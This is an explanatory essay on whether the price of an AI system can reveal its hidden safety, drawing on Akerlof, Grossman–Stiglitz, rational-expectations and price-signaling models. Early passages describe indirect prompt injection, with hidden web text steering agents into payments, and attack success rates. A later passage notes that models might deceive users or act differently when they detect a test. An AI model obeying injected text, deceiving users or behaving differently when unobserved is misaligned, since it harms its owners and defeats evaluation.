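# Can the Price of an AI System Show How Safe It Is?

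## Background: hidden safety, prices and buyers who disagree

A buyer can look up the price of an AI system in a minute and learn most of what the system does in a few days of trial. Its safety, meaning how likely it is to harm its owner or other people once in use, is much harder to find out. Economists have an old reason to think the price might help. Sellers know things about their products that buyers don't, and this knowledge affects how much they charge, so someone who watches prices closely might be able to infer what the sellers know. It is unclear whether this works for AI safety, partly because two buyers who see the same price can draw opposite conclusions from it.

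Suppose a freight broker wants an AI agent to compare quotes on suppliers' websites and pay the invoices. An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps by itself, opening web pages and running other software. Two agents are available, one at $10 per task and one at $6, and both do the work equally well in a week's trial. But the broker can't find out whether either agent would follow an instruction hidden in a supplier's web page to send the payment somewhere else.

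Security researchers call this attack an indirect prompt injection. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Emails, documents and code repositories expose agents to the same attack, according to Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), a group that includes staff of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic as well as British and American government testers. The attack works because a language model predicts the next token (a short chunk of text) from all the text so far, with no built-in separation between its owner's instructions and the material it is reading. For this reason, the British cyber-security agency NCSC warned in 2025 that nobody may ever fully fix the weakness.

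The broker could run some attacks, but the results would depend heavily on the set-up. VentureBeat reviewed the test results that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 injection attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical screen, with extended reasoning and no extra safeguards, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time, and the rate of successful breaches reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Later models do far better. For Claude Opus 5, The Decoder reported no successful attack in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of the attacks an agent will meet, zero successes would still fit a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Real attacks also aren't a random sample, because attackers look for whatever the tests missed.

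The $10 and the $6 are headline prices, written p, which a buyer sees and pays at purchase. The hidden harm, written φ, is what the broker can expect to lose afterwards in diverted payments and cleanup costs. The real cost of a task is p + φ, but the broker sees only p. If the $10 agent's hidden harm is $1 per task, the $6 agent is the better buy as long as its own hidden harm is below $5.

### How frontier AI is sold

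Real prices are more complicated than $10 and $6. Software developers who build on a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) usually pay by the token, with a higher rate for text the model writes than for text it reads. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a model released in November 2026, lists rates of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, a fifth less than the previous version cost. Individuals mostly subscribe. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, listed Anthropic's Pro plan at $20 a month in 2026 and a plan with much higher usage limits at $100. Companies can pay $20 per seat per month plus their usage at token rates, or negotiate their own contracts, but outsiders learn little from prices settled in private.

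Some developers also publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. The buyer then pays for hardware to run the model or pays a hosting company to run it. Several hosts may sell access to the same weights at different prices. The price difference can't reflect how the developer trained the model, but it may reflect filters that only some hosts add.

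Token rates are also a poor guide to what a job costs. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 averaged $6.72 per task at one of its effort settings on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a model's code is good enough to merge into real open-source projects. Claude Opus 5.5, whose token rates are half as high, averaged $12.82 at its top setting for nearly the same score. At its top setting, Fable cost $44.70 per task and scored lower than it did at a cheaper setting. So buyers have to work out what a system will cost them before they even try to judge its safety, which is hidden.

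Like resistance to injection, a model's tendency to deceive its users or act against their wishes when nobody is checking is hidden from buyers. Anthropic reported a low level of such behavior for Claude Mythos 5, based on its own automated assessment. A customer would struggle to repeat this assessment. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* (2026) notes that Anthropic has not disclosed the model's architecture, training data or training methods. Good behavior under test is also weak evidence about a model that might behave differently when it detects a test.

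The strength of a model's safeguards against misuse is also hard to judge, because ordinary customers never encounter them in daily use. Anthropic blocks or limits Fable 5.2's help with some work in biology and cybersecurity, because criminals could use that help to build weapons or mount large attacks. If these safeguards fail, most of the victims will be strangers to the buyer. φ counts only the hidden harm that the buyer bears, so it leaves out most of this damage. There is little reason to expect a price to reflect harm that neither the buyer nor the seller will pay for.

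### Search, experience and credence

Economists sort the qualities of a product by when the buyer finds out about them. Nelson, in *Advertising as Information* (1974), distinguished search qualities, which a buyer can inspect before paying, from experience qualities, which the buyer discovers only later. The style of a dress is a search quality, and the taste of canned tuna is an experience quality. Darby and Karni, in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), described a third category, credence goods, whose quality the buyer may never learn. Car repair is the standard example, because the customer can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part.

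*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) collects evidence that sellers take advantage of this. In one Swiss study, the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a physician's relative. A US government survey classified more than half of car repairs as unnecessary.

Nelson wrote about qualities rather than whole goods, which is useful here because a single AI agent has all three kinds. Its speed and token rates are search qualities. How well it handles the broker's paperwork is an experience quality. Resistance to injection is mostly a credence quality, although a theft that the broker notices does reveal something. But a year without a noticed theft could mean that the agent is robust, that no attacker has tried, or that the agent has been leaking files unnoticed. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei,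 Cau and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that users often can't verify the quality of an AI system either before or after use.

This limits how much pressure buyers can put on sellers. In Nelson's account, buyers control experience qualities mainly by not coming back. Someone who disliked the tuna buys another brand. The broker can't judge an agent's safety by using it in the same way, and there is no equivalent of the old advice to have the mechanic put the replaced part in the trunk. The problem is also worse than in car repair because the mechanic knows whether the part was broken, while the maker of an agent knows more about injection than its customers do but still doesn't know everything.

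### Adverse selection: the used-car market

Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) is the classic account of what happens to a market when buyers can't see quality. Its example is used cars, "lemon" being American slang for a bad one. In dollar terms, suppose the cars are worth anything from $0 to $2,000 to their owners, spread evenly over that range, and every buyer values any given car at one and a half times what it is worth to its owner. If everyone could see quality and buyers had enough money, all the cars would be sold and both sides would gain.

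If only the owners know what their cars are worth, buyers can't tell one car from another, so all cars sell at one price. An owner sells only if that price is at least what the car is worth to them.

| Price | Cars on offer, by worth to owner | Average worth to owner | Average worth to a buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $0 to $2,000 | $1,000 | $1,500 |
| $1,500 | $0 to $1,500 | $750 | $1,125 |
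| $1,000 | $0 to $1,000 | $500 | $750 |
| $500 | $0 to $500 | $250 | $375 |

At every price, the average car on offer is worth less to a buyer than the price. A price of p (up to $2,000) brings out cars worth an average of p/2 to their owners, and therefore 3p/4 to buyers. Cutting the price doesn't help, because each cut drives away the owners of the best remaining cars. As a result, nobody trades. Economists call this adverse selection, meaning that a market with hidden quality tends to attract the sellers who are worst for buyers.

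For agents, adverse selection would work through costs. Defending an agent against injection takes staff and computing time. If buyers can't tell a well-defended agent from a poorly defended one, both sell for the same price, and the more careful maker has higher costs. Akerlof noticed that the reward for good quality in such a market goes mostly to sellers as a group, because it raises their average quality, so each seller has a reason to skimp. AI sells very well, so the complete collapse in the example clearly doesn't describe it. AI companies also have reputations and set different prices. Adverse selection still puts some pressure on this market, but we don't yet know how much.

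Akerlof assumes that buyers can't judge a single car but know exactly how average quality changes with price. In practice, people apparently find even the average hard to judge. In an experiment by Erlei and colleagues, participants could hand tasks to AI systems from a pool that contained some bad ones. With no information about the individual systems, they used AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when they were common, and ten rounds of practice helped only slightly.

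### Three questions about a price

The used-car table makes it possible to separate three questions that are easy to run together.

A price can reveal hidden facts about an AI system's safety only if those facts affect the price. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and only vetted users can access Mythos. Franzen reports that both have the same prices, $8 and $40 per million tokens, so nobody could work out from the prices which product has which safeguards.

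Whether a buyer can extract the information in a price depends on what that buyer believes. Someone who knows the rule behind the table sees a price of $1,000, concludes that the average car on offer is worth $750 to a buyer, and walks away. Another buyer believes that the average used car is worth $1,000 to its owner whatever the price. This buyer expects to get $1,500 of value, pays the $1,000, and loses $250 on average. The price held the same information for both buyers, but the second didn't extract it. That mistake also keeps the market going, since cars change hands that would otherwise have stayed with their owners.

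A price can reveal more about a market as a whole than about any one product in it. A price of $1,000 reveals the average quality of the cars on offer, but it reveals only that the car in front of the buyer is worth somewhere between nothing and $1,000. The same distinction applies to the model in *Competitive Markets with Imperfectly Discerning Consumers* (Antler and Spiegler, 2025). There, a price can reveal the state, written θ, which is the set of market-wide facts that determine how much hidden harm is possible. Sellers know the state and buyers don't. To certify a product is to give a buyer sound grounds for believing a stated safety property of that particular product. A price can reveal the state perfectly without certifying any product, because some sellers do more harm than others and chance determines which seller a buyer gets.

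### Two buyers, one low price

The mistaken car buyer had a wrong number in mind. More interesting mistakes are possible, by people whose numbers are all correct.

Suppose that agents of the kind the broker wants used to cost $10 per task and now cost $6 across the market. The price fell because the makers switched to more efficient chips and stopped doing some of their safety work. The broker, who follows the chip industry, attributes the low price to the chips. An accountant who has seen suppliers skimp on quality before attributes it to skipped safety work. Each is right about one cause but overlooks the other. Economists would say that they have different subjective models. A subjective model is a buyer's own, possibly incomplete, picture of which facts drive prices and hidden harm.

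Suppose hidden harm costs $1 per task when makers do the safety work and $6 when they skip it, and past records show that makers skipped it in half of the periods when chips were efficient. The broker looks at the periods with efficient chips and finds average harm of $3.50. The accountant looks at the periods with skipped safety work and finds $6. An agent's price is $6 per task, and paying a clerk to do the task by hand would cost $11. The broker expects the agent to cost $6 + $3.50 = $9.50 in total and buys it. The accountant expects $6 + $6 = $12 and keeps the clerk. This time makers did skip the safety work, so the accountant is right and the broker loses $1 per task, although the broker read the statistics correctly.

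Buyers can disagree in the same way about actual price cuts. Franzen reports that when Anthropic lowered its token rates by 20% with Fable 5.2, it also said the new model generates text up to 30% faster. A buyer who thinks like the broker will take the speed as a sign that efficiency explains the lower price. The speed does make that explanation more plausible, but it isn't evidence that the company spent more or less on safety.

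Antler and Spiegler illustrate the reasoning with a hotel room. A guest sees a low rate and wonders whether breakfast and the spa cost extra. The guest infers the season or the location from the rate, then infers the likely extras from the season or location. Both steps can rest on accurate long-run data. The error comes from factors the guest never thought to consider. It occurs even when the price is fully revealing, meaning that the price differs in every state, so anyone who knew the rule linking prices to states could work out the state.

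## How a market price can reveal what only some traders know

Economists usually trace the idea that people can learn from prices to an argument against central planning. Hayek (1945) wrote in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that nobody has all the knowledge an economy runs on. Much of it concerns temporary local circumstances, such as an idle machine or a ship about to sail half empty, and a planning board couldn't collect it in time. In his example, the price of tin rises because someone has found a new use for it or a source of supply has failed. Buyers everywhere then use less tin and switch to substitutes, although hardly any of them know what happened.

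Hayek stressed that users of tin don't need to know which of the two causes made it scarce. A can maker cares that tin has become expensive, but the metal is the same whatever the reason. But the freight broker does need to know why AI agents became cheaper, so the price helps only if the broker can infer the cause from it.

### Working backwards from a price

In Sanford Grossman's 1976 model of a stock market, each trader has a private estimate of what a share will pay out, equal to the true payout plus an error. The market price is a weighted average of what everyone expected beforehand and the average private estimate, minus a fixed allowance for risk. Anyone who knows the weights can therefore calculate the average estimate from the price. Grossman wrote, in a line quoted by Knowledge at Wharton, that "the equilibrium price summarizes all the information in the market". If 100 traders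 make independent errors of about $10 each, their average is off by about $1, so the price is a much better guide than any one trader's research.

Traders can learn what others know from a price only if they know how prices relate to information. Radner (1979), in *Rational Expectations Equilibrium*, describes traders as having "models" of this relationship. But the relationship depends on what traders believe, because their beliefs affect what they buy. A rational-expectations equilibrium is a market outcome in which supply equals demand and every buyer draws correct inferences from the price.

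Suppose that 100 companies each have 1,000 tasks a month that an agent could do. The cost of doing a task by hand varies by company and is spread evenly from $0 to $20. The makers of agents have enough capacity to serve 50 companies. The agents are equally likely to be all fairly safe, with hidden harm of $1 per task, or all risky, with hidden harm of $5 per task. Half of the companies, across the whole range of costs, have security staff who know which is true, and the other half know only the odds. A company buys if the price plus the hidden harm it expects is less than its cost of doing the work by hand.

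Suppose first that the uninformed companies ignore the price and expect the average harm, $3. If agents are safe, supply equals demand at a price of $8. Informed companies expect a total cost of $9, so 55% of them buy. Uninformed companies expect $11, so 45% of them buy, for a total of 50 companies. If agents are risky, the same calculation gives a price of $6. An uninformed company that could do the work by hand for $10 then buys an agent, expecting a total cost of $9, but ends up paying $11.

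Companies that keep records will eventually notice that little harm follows a price of $8 and a lot of harm follows a price of $6. Once the uninformed companies use this pattern, they are willing to pay more when agents are safe and less when agents are risky, which pushes the two prices further apart.

| | Agents are safe | Agents are risky |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden harm per task | $1 | $5 |
| Price if uninformed companies ignore it | $8 | $6 |
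| Price once they infer the state from it | $9 | $5 |
| Total cost once they infer the state from it | $10 | $10 |

The process stops at $9 and $5. The higher price still means safe agents and the lower one still means risky agents, so nobody has a reason to change their beliefs. This is a rational-expectations equilibrium with fully revealing prices, so the uninformed companies now act as if they had their own security staff. *Aggregation of Information in Simple Market Mechanisms*, a chapter by the economist Xavier Vives, uses this as the test of whether a market aggregates information, requiring the same outcome as if everyone had shared what they knew.

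The uninformed companies needed records of past harm to learn how much harm goes with each price. Shareholders eventually see what their shares pay out, and *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) assumes that traders have seen many pairs of prices and returns. Buyers of AI agents may never find out about a leaked file, so their records will be much worse. If they notice only half of the harm, they will conclude that a $5 price goes with $2.50 of harm and buy too much.

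### When prices reveal everything and when they don't

Radner proved that if traders' information can take only a finite number of forms, a fully revealing equilibrium exists "generically", meaning that the exceptions depend on exact numerical coincidences. For example, suppose that makers can serve 40 companies when agents are risky and 60 when they are safe, and that uninformed companies can't observe capacity. If every company knew the state, the price would be $7 in both states, because the extra capacity would exactly cancel the effect of better safety. But then the uninformed companies couldn't infer the state from the price. They would go back to expecting $3 of harm, and the price would be $8 when agents are risky and $6 when they are safe, which would let them infer the state after all. Since neither set of prices is consistent with what companies could infer from it, no rational-expectations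 equilibrium exists.

*The Existence of Rational Expectations Equilibrium* (Allen and Jordan, 1998) also presents a simple counterexample to existence before reviewing the conditions that rule such cases out. In the agent market, changing the larger capacity from 60 companies to 61 is enough to rule it out. Risky agents then sell for $7.00 and safe ones for $6.80, so everyone can tell them apart. This satisfies the theorem, but it should worry a real buyer. The 20-cent difference in price reflects a $4 difference in hidden harm, and a buyer who assumed that higher prices mean better safety would mistake the risky agents for the safe ones.

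Prices are less able to reveal hidden facts that can vary continuously. Allen (1981), in *Generic Existence of Completely Revealing Equilibria for Economies with Uncertainty*, proved that most economies still have fully revealing prices, but only if the hidden facts vary in few enough dimensions. Buyers generally can't work out two continuously varying quantities from one price, just as they can't work out two numbers from their sum. If capacity could be anything between 40 and 60 companies, many prices would be compatible with both safe agents and risky ones. Economists call such prices partially revealing, because buyers could still use them to improve their guesses.

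Some hidden facts don't affect the price. If no company in the example had security staff, everyone would expect $3 of harm and the price would be $7 in both states. Two states can also have the same price when only sellers know the state. Antler and Spiegler prove that prices in their model reveal the state if, in every state, some sellers enter the market and some stay out. But two states can share a price if all sellers trade in both.

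Galanis and Mikhalishchev, two economists at Durham University, discuss Michael Ostrovsky's proof that trading aggregates information for a class of securities called separable. Whether a security is separable depends on who trades it and what they know, and a small change in either can make it no longer separable. Someone who doesn't know who is in the market therefore can't be sure that its price is a good predictor.

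### Who would pay for the safety tests?

So far we have assumed, without giving a reason, that some companies have security staff. Now suppose that nobody knows the state at first, that capacity is again 50 companies, and that finding out the state requires expensive tests. The freight broker, whose clerk costs $11 per task, has to decide whether to pay for the tests.

The price is $7 in both states, so without tests the broker expects a total cost of $10 and saves $1 per task on average by using an agent. With tests, the broker would buy only when agents are safe, saving $3, and would keep the clerk otherwise, for an average saving of $1.50 per task. The tests are therefore worth 50 cents per task, or $500 a month. If they cost $300 a month, the broker should pay for them.

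But other companies can watch the price. Suppose that companies making up 1% of the market run the tests and adjust their purchases accordingly. This moves the price to $7.02 when agents are safe and to $6.98 when they are risky. If nothing else moves the price, everybody else can tell from it whether agents are safe. They adjust their purchases too, and the price soon moves to $9 or $5. Companies that paid nothing now know as much as those that paid $300, so each tester would do better to stop testing and read the price. If they all stop, the price returns to $7 in both states, and testing becomes profitable again.

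Grossman and Stiglitz proved that an asset market has the same problem. In their model, traders can pay a fixed cost to learn part of what an asset will return. If prices reveal everything the informed traders know, nobody gains by buying the information. But if nobody buys it, prices reveal none of it, and the first trader to buy it would profit, provided it is cheap enough. The market therefore has no equilibrium, a result economists call the Grossman–Stiglitz paradox.

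The usual reply, which Grossman and Stiglitz themselves give, is that real prices are noisy: they also move for reasons unrelated to anyone's research, which lets informed traders hide what they know. In the agent market, capacity for one more company would lower the price by 20 cents. If capacity often changes by that much and outsiders can't see it, they can't detect a gap of four cents, and the testers keep most of their advantage. As more companies test, the gap widens and becomes easier to detect, so the reward for testing shrinks. The number of testers settles where one more would just break even.

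Their model makes this precise. Write s for the information that traders can buy, λ for the share of traders who buy it, x for the supply of the asset and x̄ for its average. Let a measure traders' dislike of risk, and let σ² be the variance in the asset's return that remains even for someone who knows s. An uninformed trader can work out from the price only the quantity

w = s − (aσ²/λ)(x − x̄),

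which is the information plus an error caused by surprises in supply. The error gets smaller as more traders become informed. Now let c be the cost of the information, and n the variance that it explains divided by the variance it leaves unexplained. When some traders buy the information and others don't, their equations imply that the squared correlation between the price and the information is

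1 − (e^(2ac) − 1)/n.

If the information explains half of the total variance, then n = 1. If cost and risk aversion are such that e^(2ac) = 1.2, the squared correlation is 0.80, and halving the cost raises it to about 0.90, so cheaper tests would make prices more informative. The amount of noise doesn't appear in the formula because more noise makes research more profitable, so more traders do it, and in this model the two effects cancel exactly. This cancellation probably depends on the model's special assumptions about risk and probability, since Grossman and Stiglitz say they couldn't prove their conjectures in general.

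Noise helps the broker less than it helps a stock trader. A trader who discovers that a share is underpriced can buy more of it, so the reward for research can be very large. The broker has only 1,000 tasks a month, so the tests would be worth at most $500 a month to it, even if competitors learned nothing from the price. A serious testing program for a frontier model would cost far more than that, so a buyer of this size would never fund one alone.

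This kind of testing may also not benefit buyers as a group. *On the Informational Role of Prices with Rational Expectations* (Qin and Hu, 2006) finds that in a market like Grossman's, traders' expected utility falls as more of them become informed. Something similar happens in the agent market because its capacity is fixed. When the broker turns down a risky agent, another company that doesn't know about the risk takes it. The broker avoids a loss, but the total harm barely changes. Testing reduces total harm only if makers respond by selling fewer risky agents or making them safer.

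### Prices in the laboratory

These models assume that people are very good at interpreting prices, and economists have tested this in small laboratory markets. In the classic experiments, reported in Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder's *Efficiency of Experimental Security Markets with Insider Information* (1982), about a dozen participants traded an asset whose payout depended on a randomly drawn state. The payout also differed between participants, which gave them a reason to trade. Some of them knew the state, and the others didn't know who these insiders were. After some rounds of practice, prices came close to the rational-expectations prediction. The insiders ended up earning about as much as everyone else, as the paradox predicts if prices reveal inside information.

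*Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets* (1988) gave participants a harder problem, because no single person knew which of three possible states was the true one. If it was X, Plott and Sunder told some participants that it wasn't Y and the rest that it wasn't Z, so the two clues together identified the state. Prices did not reliably reveal the state when participants traded a single asset that paid different people different amounts. They were much more reliable when the asset paid everyone the same amount. They were also more reliable when participants could trade three assets, each of which paid out in only one of the states.

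Both changes make sense given the theory. If everyone values the asset equally, a trader who sees someone else pay a high price can infer that the buyer has information rather than unusual tastes. With three assets, traders also have three prices to learn from. Learning about AI safety from prices looks more like the harder version of the problem, since one company may know about injection attacks and another about leaked data. Companies also differ a lot in how much a given failure would cost them, just as traders in the markets that failed differed in how much they valued the asset.

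More recent experiments have looked at how traders infer information from prices. Ngangoué and Weizsäcker (2021), in *Learning from Unrealized versus Realized Prices*, compared two ways of trading. In one, participants submitted bids that depended on the price before they knew what it would be. In the other, they saw the price and then decided. A given price carried the same information in both, but participants largely neglected that information when the price was hypothetical. When they could see the price, they responded to it roughly as the theory predicts.

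This is fairly good news for buyers of AI, because developers publish their token rates and most customers see them before they buy. A company that decides in January to buy any agent costing less than $7 has a harder task, because it has to imagine what a price of $5 would imply about safety before anyone has quoted it. Stock trading falls between these two cases, according to UCLA Anderson Review, since traders can see recent prices but often don't know the exact price they will get.

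Explaining where the numbers come from also seems to help. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) discusses a well-known puzzle that asks how likely it is that a woman with a positive mammogram has cancer. Most people's answers are far too high because they neglect how rare the disease is. They do better if the puzzle mentions that harmless cysts cause some of the positive results. Similarly, a buyer might interpret a low price better after hearing about several specific things that can lower it. Higher stakes don't help much. Ambuehl and colleagues report that many errors of judgment persist, sometimes slightly weakened, even when experimenters greatly increase the payments, so there isn't much reason to expect a buyer to read prices correctly just because the contract is large.

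A partial explanation can even do harm, because people who learn of one plausible cause of an outcome put less weight on other causes. Psychologists call this explaining away, and it is often reasonable. But a buyer who hears that efficient chips lowered an agent's price will become less suspicious about skipped safety work, and in the freight broker's market both had happened.

### Why people misread prices

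Cursed equilibrium, which Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin proposed in 2005, is one of several accounts of why people draw the wrong conclusion from a price. It is named after the winner's curse, the tendency of auction winners to overpay because whoever most overestimates an item's value is likely to win it. Cursed people correctly predict how others behave on average, but underestimate how much that behavior depends on what others know. In the agent market with 50 informed companies, a fully cursed buyer expects $3 of harm at any price. A half-cursed buyer expects an amount halfway between $3 and the true harm, or $2 when agents are safe and $4 when they are risky. If all the uninformed companies were half-cursed, the prices would be $8.50 when agents are safe and $5.50 when they are risky. These prices still differ, so anyone who knew the rule could infer from them whether agents are safe,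 even though half of the market doesn't fully do so.

In Philippe Jehiel's model of analogy-based expectations, also from 2005, players sort situations into classes and learn only how other people behave on average in each class. A software buyer who did the same could misjudge harm. Suppose that accounting programs that sell for $5 cause $1 of harm, agents that sell for $5 cause $5 of harm, and the buyer has equal experience of both. A buyer who files them all under "cheap software" will expect $3 of harm from either, which is the correct average for the class but too high for the accounting programs and too low for the agents.

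In 2020, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson described model-based inference, in which people explain the world with only a few of the factors that matter and reason correctly from those. The broker who tracked chips and the accountant who tracked safety work both did this. Mailath and Samuelson found that people with different models often fail to agree even if they keep telling each other what they believe. Antler and Spiegler note that the buyers in their own model reason in much the same way.

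These accounts call for different remedies. A cursed buyer needs to look at the price and ask what other buyers might know, and Ngangoué and Weizsäcker's results suggest that seeing an actual price makes this much easier. Someone who relies on a bad analogy needs separate records for agents and accounting programs. Neither remedy would help the broker, who already looks at the price and has accurate records about agents. More years of data on prices and chips would only make the broker more confident in the estimate of $3.50. To do better, the broker would have to start tracking safety work, and the price alone would give the broker no reason to do so.

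## How one seller's price can signal the safety of its own product

In the markets described so far, supply and demand set the price, which could reveal at most whether agents in general were safe. But frontier AI companies set their own prices and change them when they like. A company's choice of price may depend on how safe its own product is, and buyers could then use the price to judge that product's safety. Such a price would be much closer to a safety certificate for the product than a market price can be.

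A seller can charge any price, whether or not its product is safe. If buyers believed that every $50 agent was safe, the makers of unsafe agents would charge $50 too. A price signals safety only if an unsafe seller would lose by copying it, so charging that price must cost the unsafe seller more than it costs the safe one.

In early models, price can signal quality because customers' later experience affects the sellers of good and bad products differently. Milgrom and Roberts, in *Price and Advertising Signals of Product Quality* (1986), considered products that people buy repeatedly. The seller of a good product can start with a low price to attract many customers, because they will come back, while the seller of a bad product would never earn the money back. Bagwell and Riordan, in *High and Declining Prices Signal Product Quality* (1991), assumed that better products cost more to make.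 In their model, the seller of a good product starts with a high price and lowers it once buyers have learned the quality from use.

Neither mechanism suits AI safety very well, because customers may use an agent for years without learning how safe it is. Liability can separate safe sellers from unsafe ones even if customers never share their experiences, as long as some victims make the seller pay compensation. Daughety and Reinganum's *Product Safety* (1995) added liability to a model of price signaling, and their *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* (2008) has a simpler version with two levels of safety.

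### Why it matters who pays for harm

Write s for the chance that a product does its job without causing harm. When it does cause harm, the seller ends up paying γ and the buyer keeps a loss of δ. The seller's full marginal cost, meaning the cost of making one more unit plus the liability the seller expects to pay on it, is

c(s) = ks + γ(1 − s),

where k measures how much more it costs to make a safer unit. At a price of p, buyers want α − (1 − s)δ − p units, where s is the level of safety they believe in and α is the most anyone would pay for a unit with no risk. The hidden harm φ is (1 − s)δ.

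Suppose one company sells an agent that handles all the paperwork for a shipment, with sales measured in thousands of jobs a month. A safe agent completes 99% of jobs without harm, and an unsafe one completes 90%. Let α = 60 and k = 20. Each failure costs $105, of which the seller at first pays $5 and the buyer pays $100.

A job then costs the safe seller $19.85 and the unsafe seller $18.50. If buyers could see which kind of agent they were getting, none would pay more than $59 for a safe job or $50 for an unsafe one. A monopolist facing this kind of demand makes the most profit by setting its price halfway between its cost and that maximum, so the safe seller would charge $39.43 and the unsafe seller $34.25.

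If buyers can't see safety, $39.43 is no use as a signal. An unsafe seller that copied it and passed for safe would earn about $410,000 a month, compared with $248,000 at its own price. To find prices that it wouldn't copy, set its profit from passing for safe equal to what it earns anyway:

(p − 18.50)(59 − p) = 248.06.

The solutions are $26.02 and $51.48. Copying is profitable only between these prices, so the safe seller has to charge either $26.02 or less, or $51.48 or more. At $26.02 it would earn $204,000 a month, less than the $227,000 it could make by letting buyers think its agent was unsafe. At $51.48 it would earn $238,000, so it charges that price.

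Now suppose the seller pays $50 of the $105 loss from each failure and the buyer bears the other $55, with everything else unchanged. Liability now makes the unsafe agent more expensive to supply, at $23 per job compared with $20.30 for the safe one. The same calculation gives $32.06 and $50.40 as the prices at which copying stops paying, but this time the safe seller earns more at the lower price.

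| | Seller pays $5, buyer keeps $100 | Seller pays $50, buyer keeps $55 |
|---|---|---|
| Full marginal cost, safe agent | $19.85 | $20.30 |
| Full marginal cost, unsafe agent | $18.50 | $23.00 |
| Safe agent's price if buyers could see safety | $39.43 | $39.88 |
| Safe agent's price when they can't | $51.48 | $32.06 |
| Unsafe agent's price, either way | $34.25 | $38.75 |
| Monthly profit on the safe agent | $238,000 | $322,000 |
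| Monthly profit on the unsafe agent | $248,000 | $248,000 |

When sellers pay little for harm, the safe seller can signal its safety with a high price, $51.48. The unsafe seller won't match it because a high price reduces sales, and each lost sale hurts the unsafe seller more, since its lower costs give it more profit on every job. When sellers pay a lot for harm, the safe seller can signal its safety with a low price, $32.06. A low price brings more sales, and the unsafe seller won't match it because it expects to pay $5 in claims on every job, while the safe seller expects to pay only 50 cents.

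In the right-hand column, the safe agent would be slightly more expensive than the unsafe one if buyers could see safety. Because they can't, the safe seller cuts its price until its agent is much cheaper. The safe seller can charge its ordinary price without an unsafe seller copying it only if the seller pays nearly all of the loss, about $97 of the $105 in this example.

Buyers could also hold other beliefs that sellers' prices would confirm. If buyers trusted only prices of $51.80 or more, the safe seller in the first case would still find it worthwhile to charge that much. Daughety and Reinganum exclude such cases with a standard rule about which beliefs are reasonable, leaving only the signal that costs the safe seller least.

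### One price, two opposite readings

An important assumption in these models is that every buyer knows how a loss would be divided. Real buyers may not know this.

Suppose two companies see an agent priced at $32.06 per job. The first has read the seller's terms of service and believes the seller would pay $5 of any loss. It concludes that a safe seller would charge at least $51.48, so this agent must be unsafe. It expects $10 of hidden harm, for a total cost of about $42. The second believes the courts would make the seller pay $50. It concludes that no unsafe seller could afford to charge so little, and expects 55 cents of hidden harm, for a total of about $32.60. If a job is worth $40 to each company, the second buys the agent and the first doesn't. At a price of $51.48, the first company would judge the agent safe and the second would judge it unsafe.

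Whichever company is wrong about liability will mistake a safe agent for an unsafe one, so its error hurts the safe seller most. Errors about unsafe agents are less serious. Both companies would correctly conclude that an agent priced at $34.25 or $38.75 was unsafe. But if the seller pays only $5, the company that expects it to pay $50 will estimate the hidden harm at $5.50 instead of $10, and may buy an agent it would be better off without. A buyer who remembered only that "cheaper means safer" would do even worse, choosing the unsafe agent at $34.25 over the safe one at $51.48.

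A small error about liability can lead a buyer to mistake the unsafe agent for the safe one. The signal changes direction where γ, the amount the seller pays for each loss, equals k, which is $20 here. If the seller pays $19, the safe agent's price is $51.22 and the unsafe agent's is $35.65. If the seller pays $21, the safe agent's price falls to $28.08, while the unsafe agent's is $35.85. At exactly $20, both agents cost the same to supply, so buyers can't use price to tell them apart.

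This is a serious problem for anyone trying to judge an AI system's safety from its price. Some safety work adds to the cost of every job, such as running a second model to check the first one's actions. But a developer pays for a lot of its training and testing once, however much it sells, and that spending isn't part of k. The direction of the signal depends on whether k or the seller's liability is larger, which buyers will find hard to tell if both are small.

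### Buyers who ignore the price, and sellers who disclose

Daughety and Reinganum also consider buyers who don't learn from the price. Suppose that one buyer in ten always assumes that an agent is safe, and that the seller pays $5 of each loss. These optimists let the unsafe seller raise its price from $34.25 to $34.70, and its monthly profit rises from $248,000 to $262,000. Because the unsafe seller already profits from optimists, it has less to gain from copying the safe seller's price. The safe seller can therefore signal its safety with a price of $50.90 instead of $51.48, and its profit rises from $238,000 to $252,000. If the seller pays $50 of each loss, optimists make both kinds of agent more expensive.

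Pessimists, who always assume that an agent is unsafe, do not affect the unsafe seller. If one buyer in ten is a pessimist and the seller pays $5, the safe seller's price falls to $50.30, and it sells slightly more but earns slightly less.

These effects matter because a seller has an alternative to signaling. It can pay an outside body to verify its safety and publish the result, then charge what it would if buyers could see safety directly. When the seller pays $5 of each loss, disclosure is worth about $145,000 a month to the safe seller. With optimists in the market, it is worth only $132,000, so the safe seller has less reason to prove its safety, and the unsafe seller wouldn't disclose even for free. Pessimists make disclosure slightly more attractive.

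Disclosure also benefits buyers, by $163,000 a month in this example, because it lowers the safe agent's price from $51.48 to $39.43. The seller ignores this benefit when deciding whether to disclose. If verification costs $200,000 a month, the seller won't pay for it, even though disclosure would bring buyers and the seller a combined benefit of $309,000 a month before that cost. At that cost, a law requiring every seller to pay for verification would help on average only if the chance that an agent is safe were above about 65%, because verifying an unsafe agent costs just as much and changes nothing in this model.

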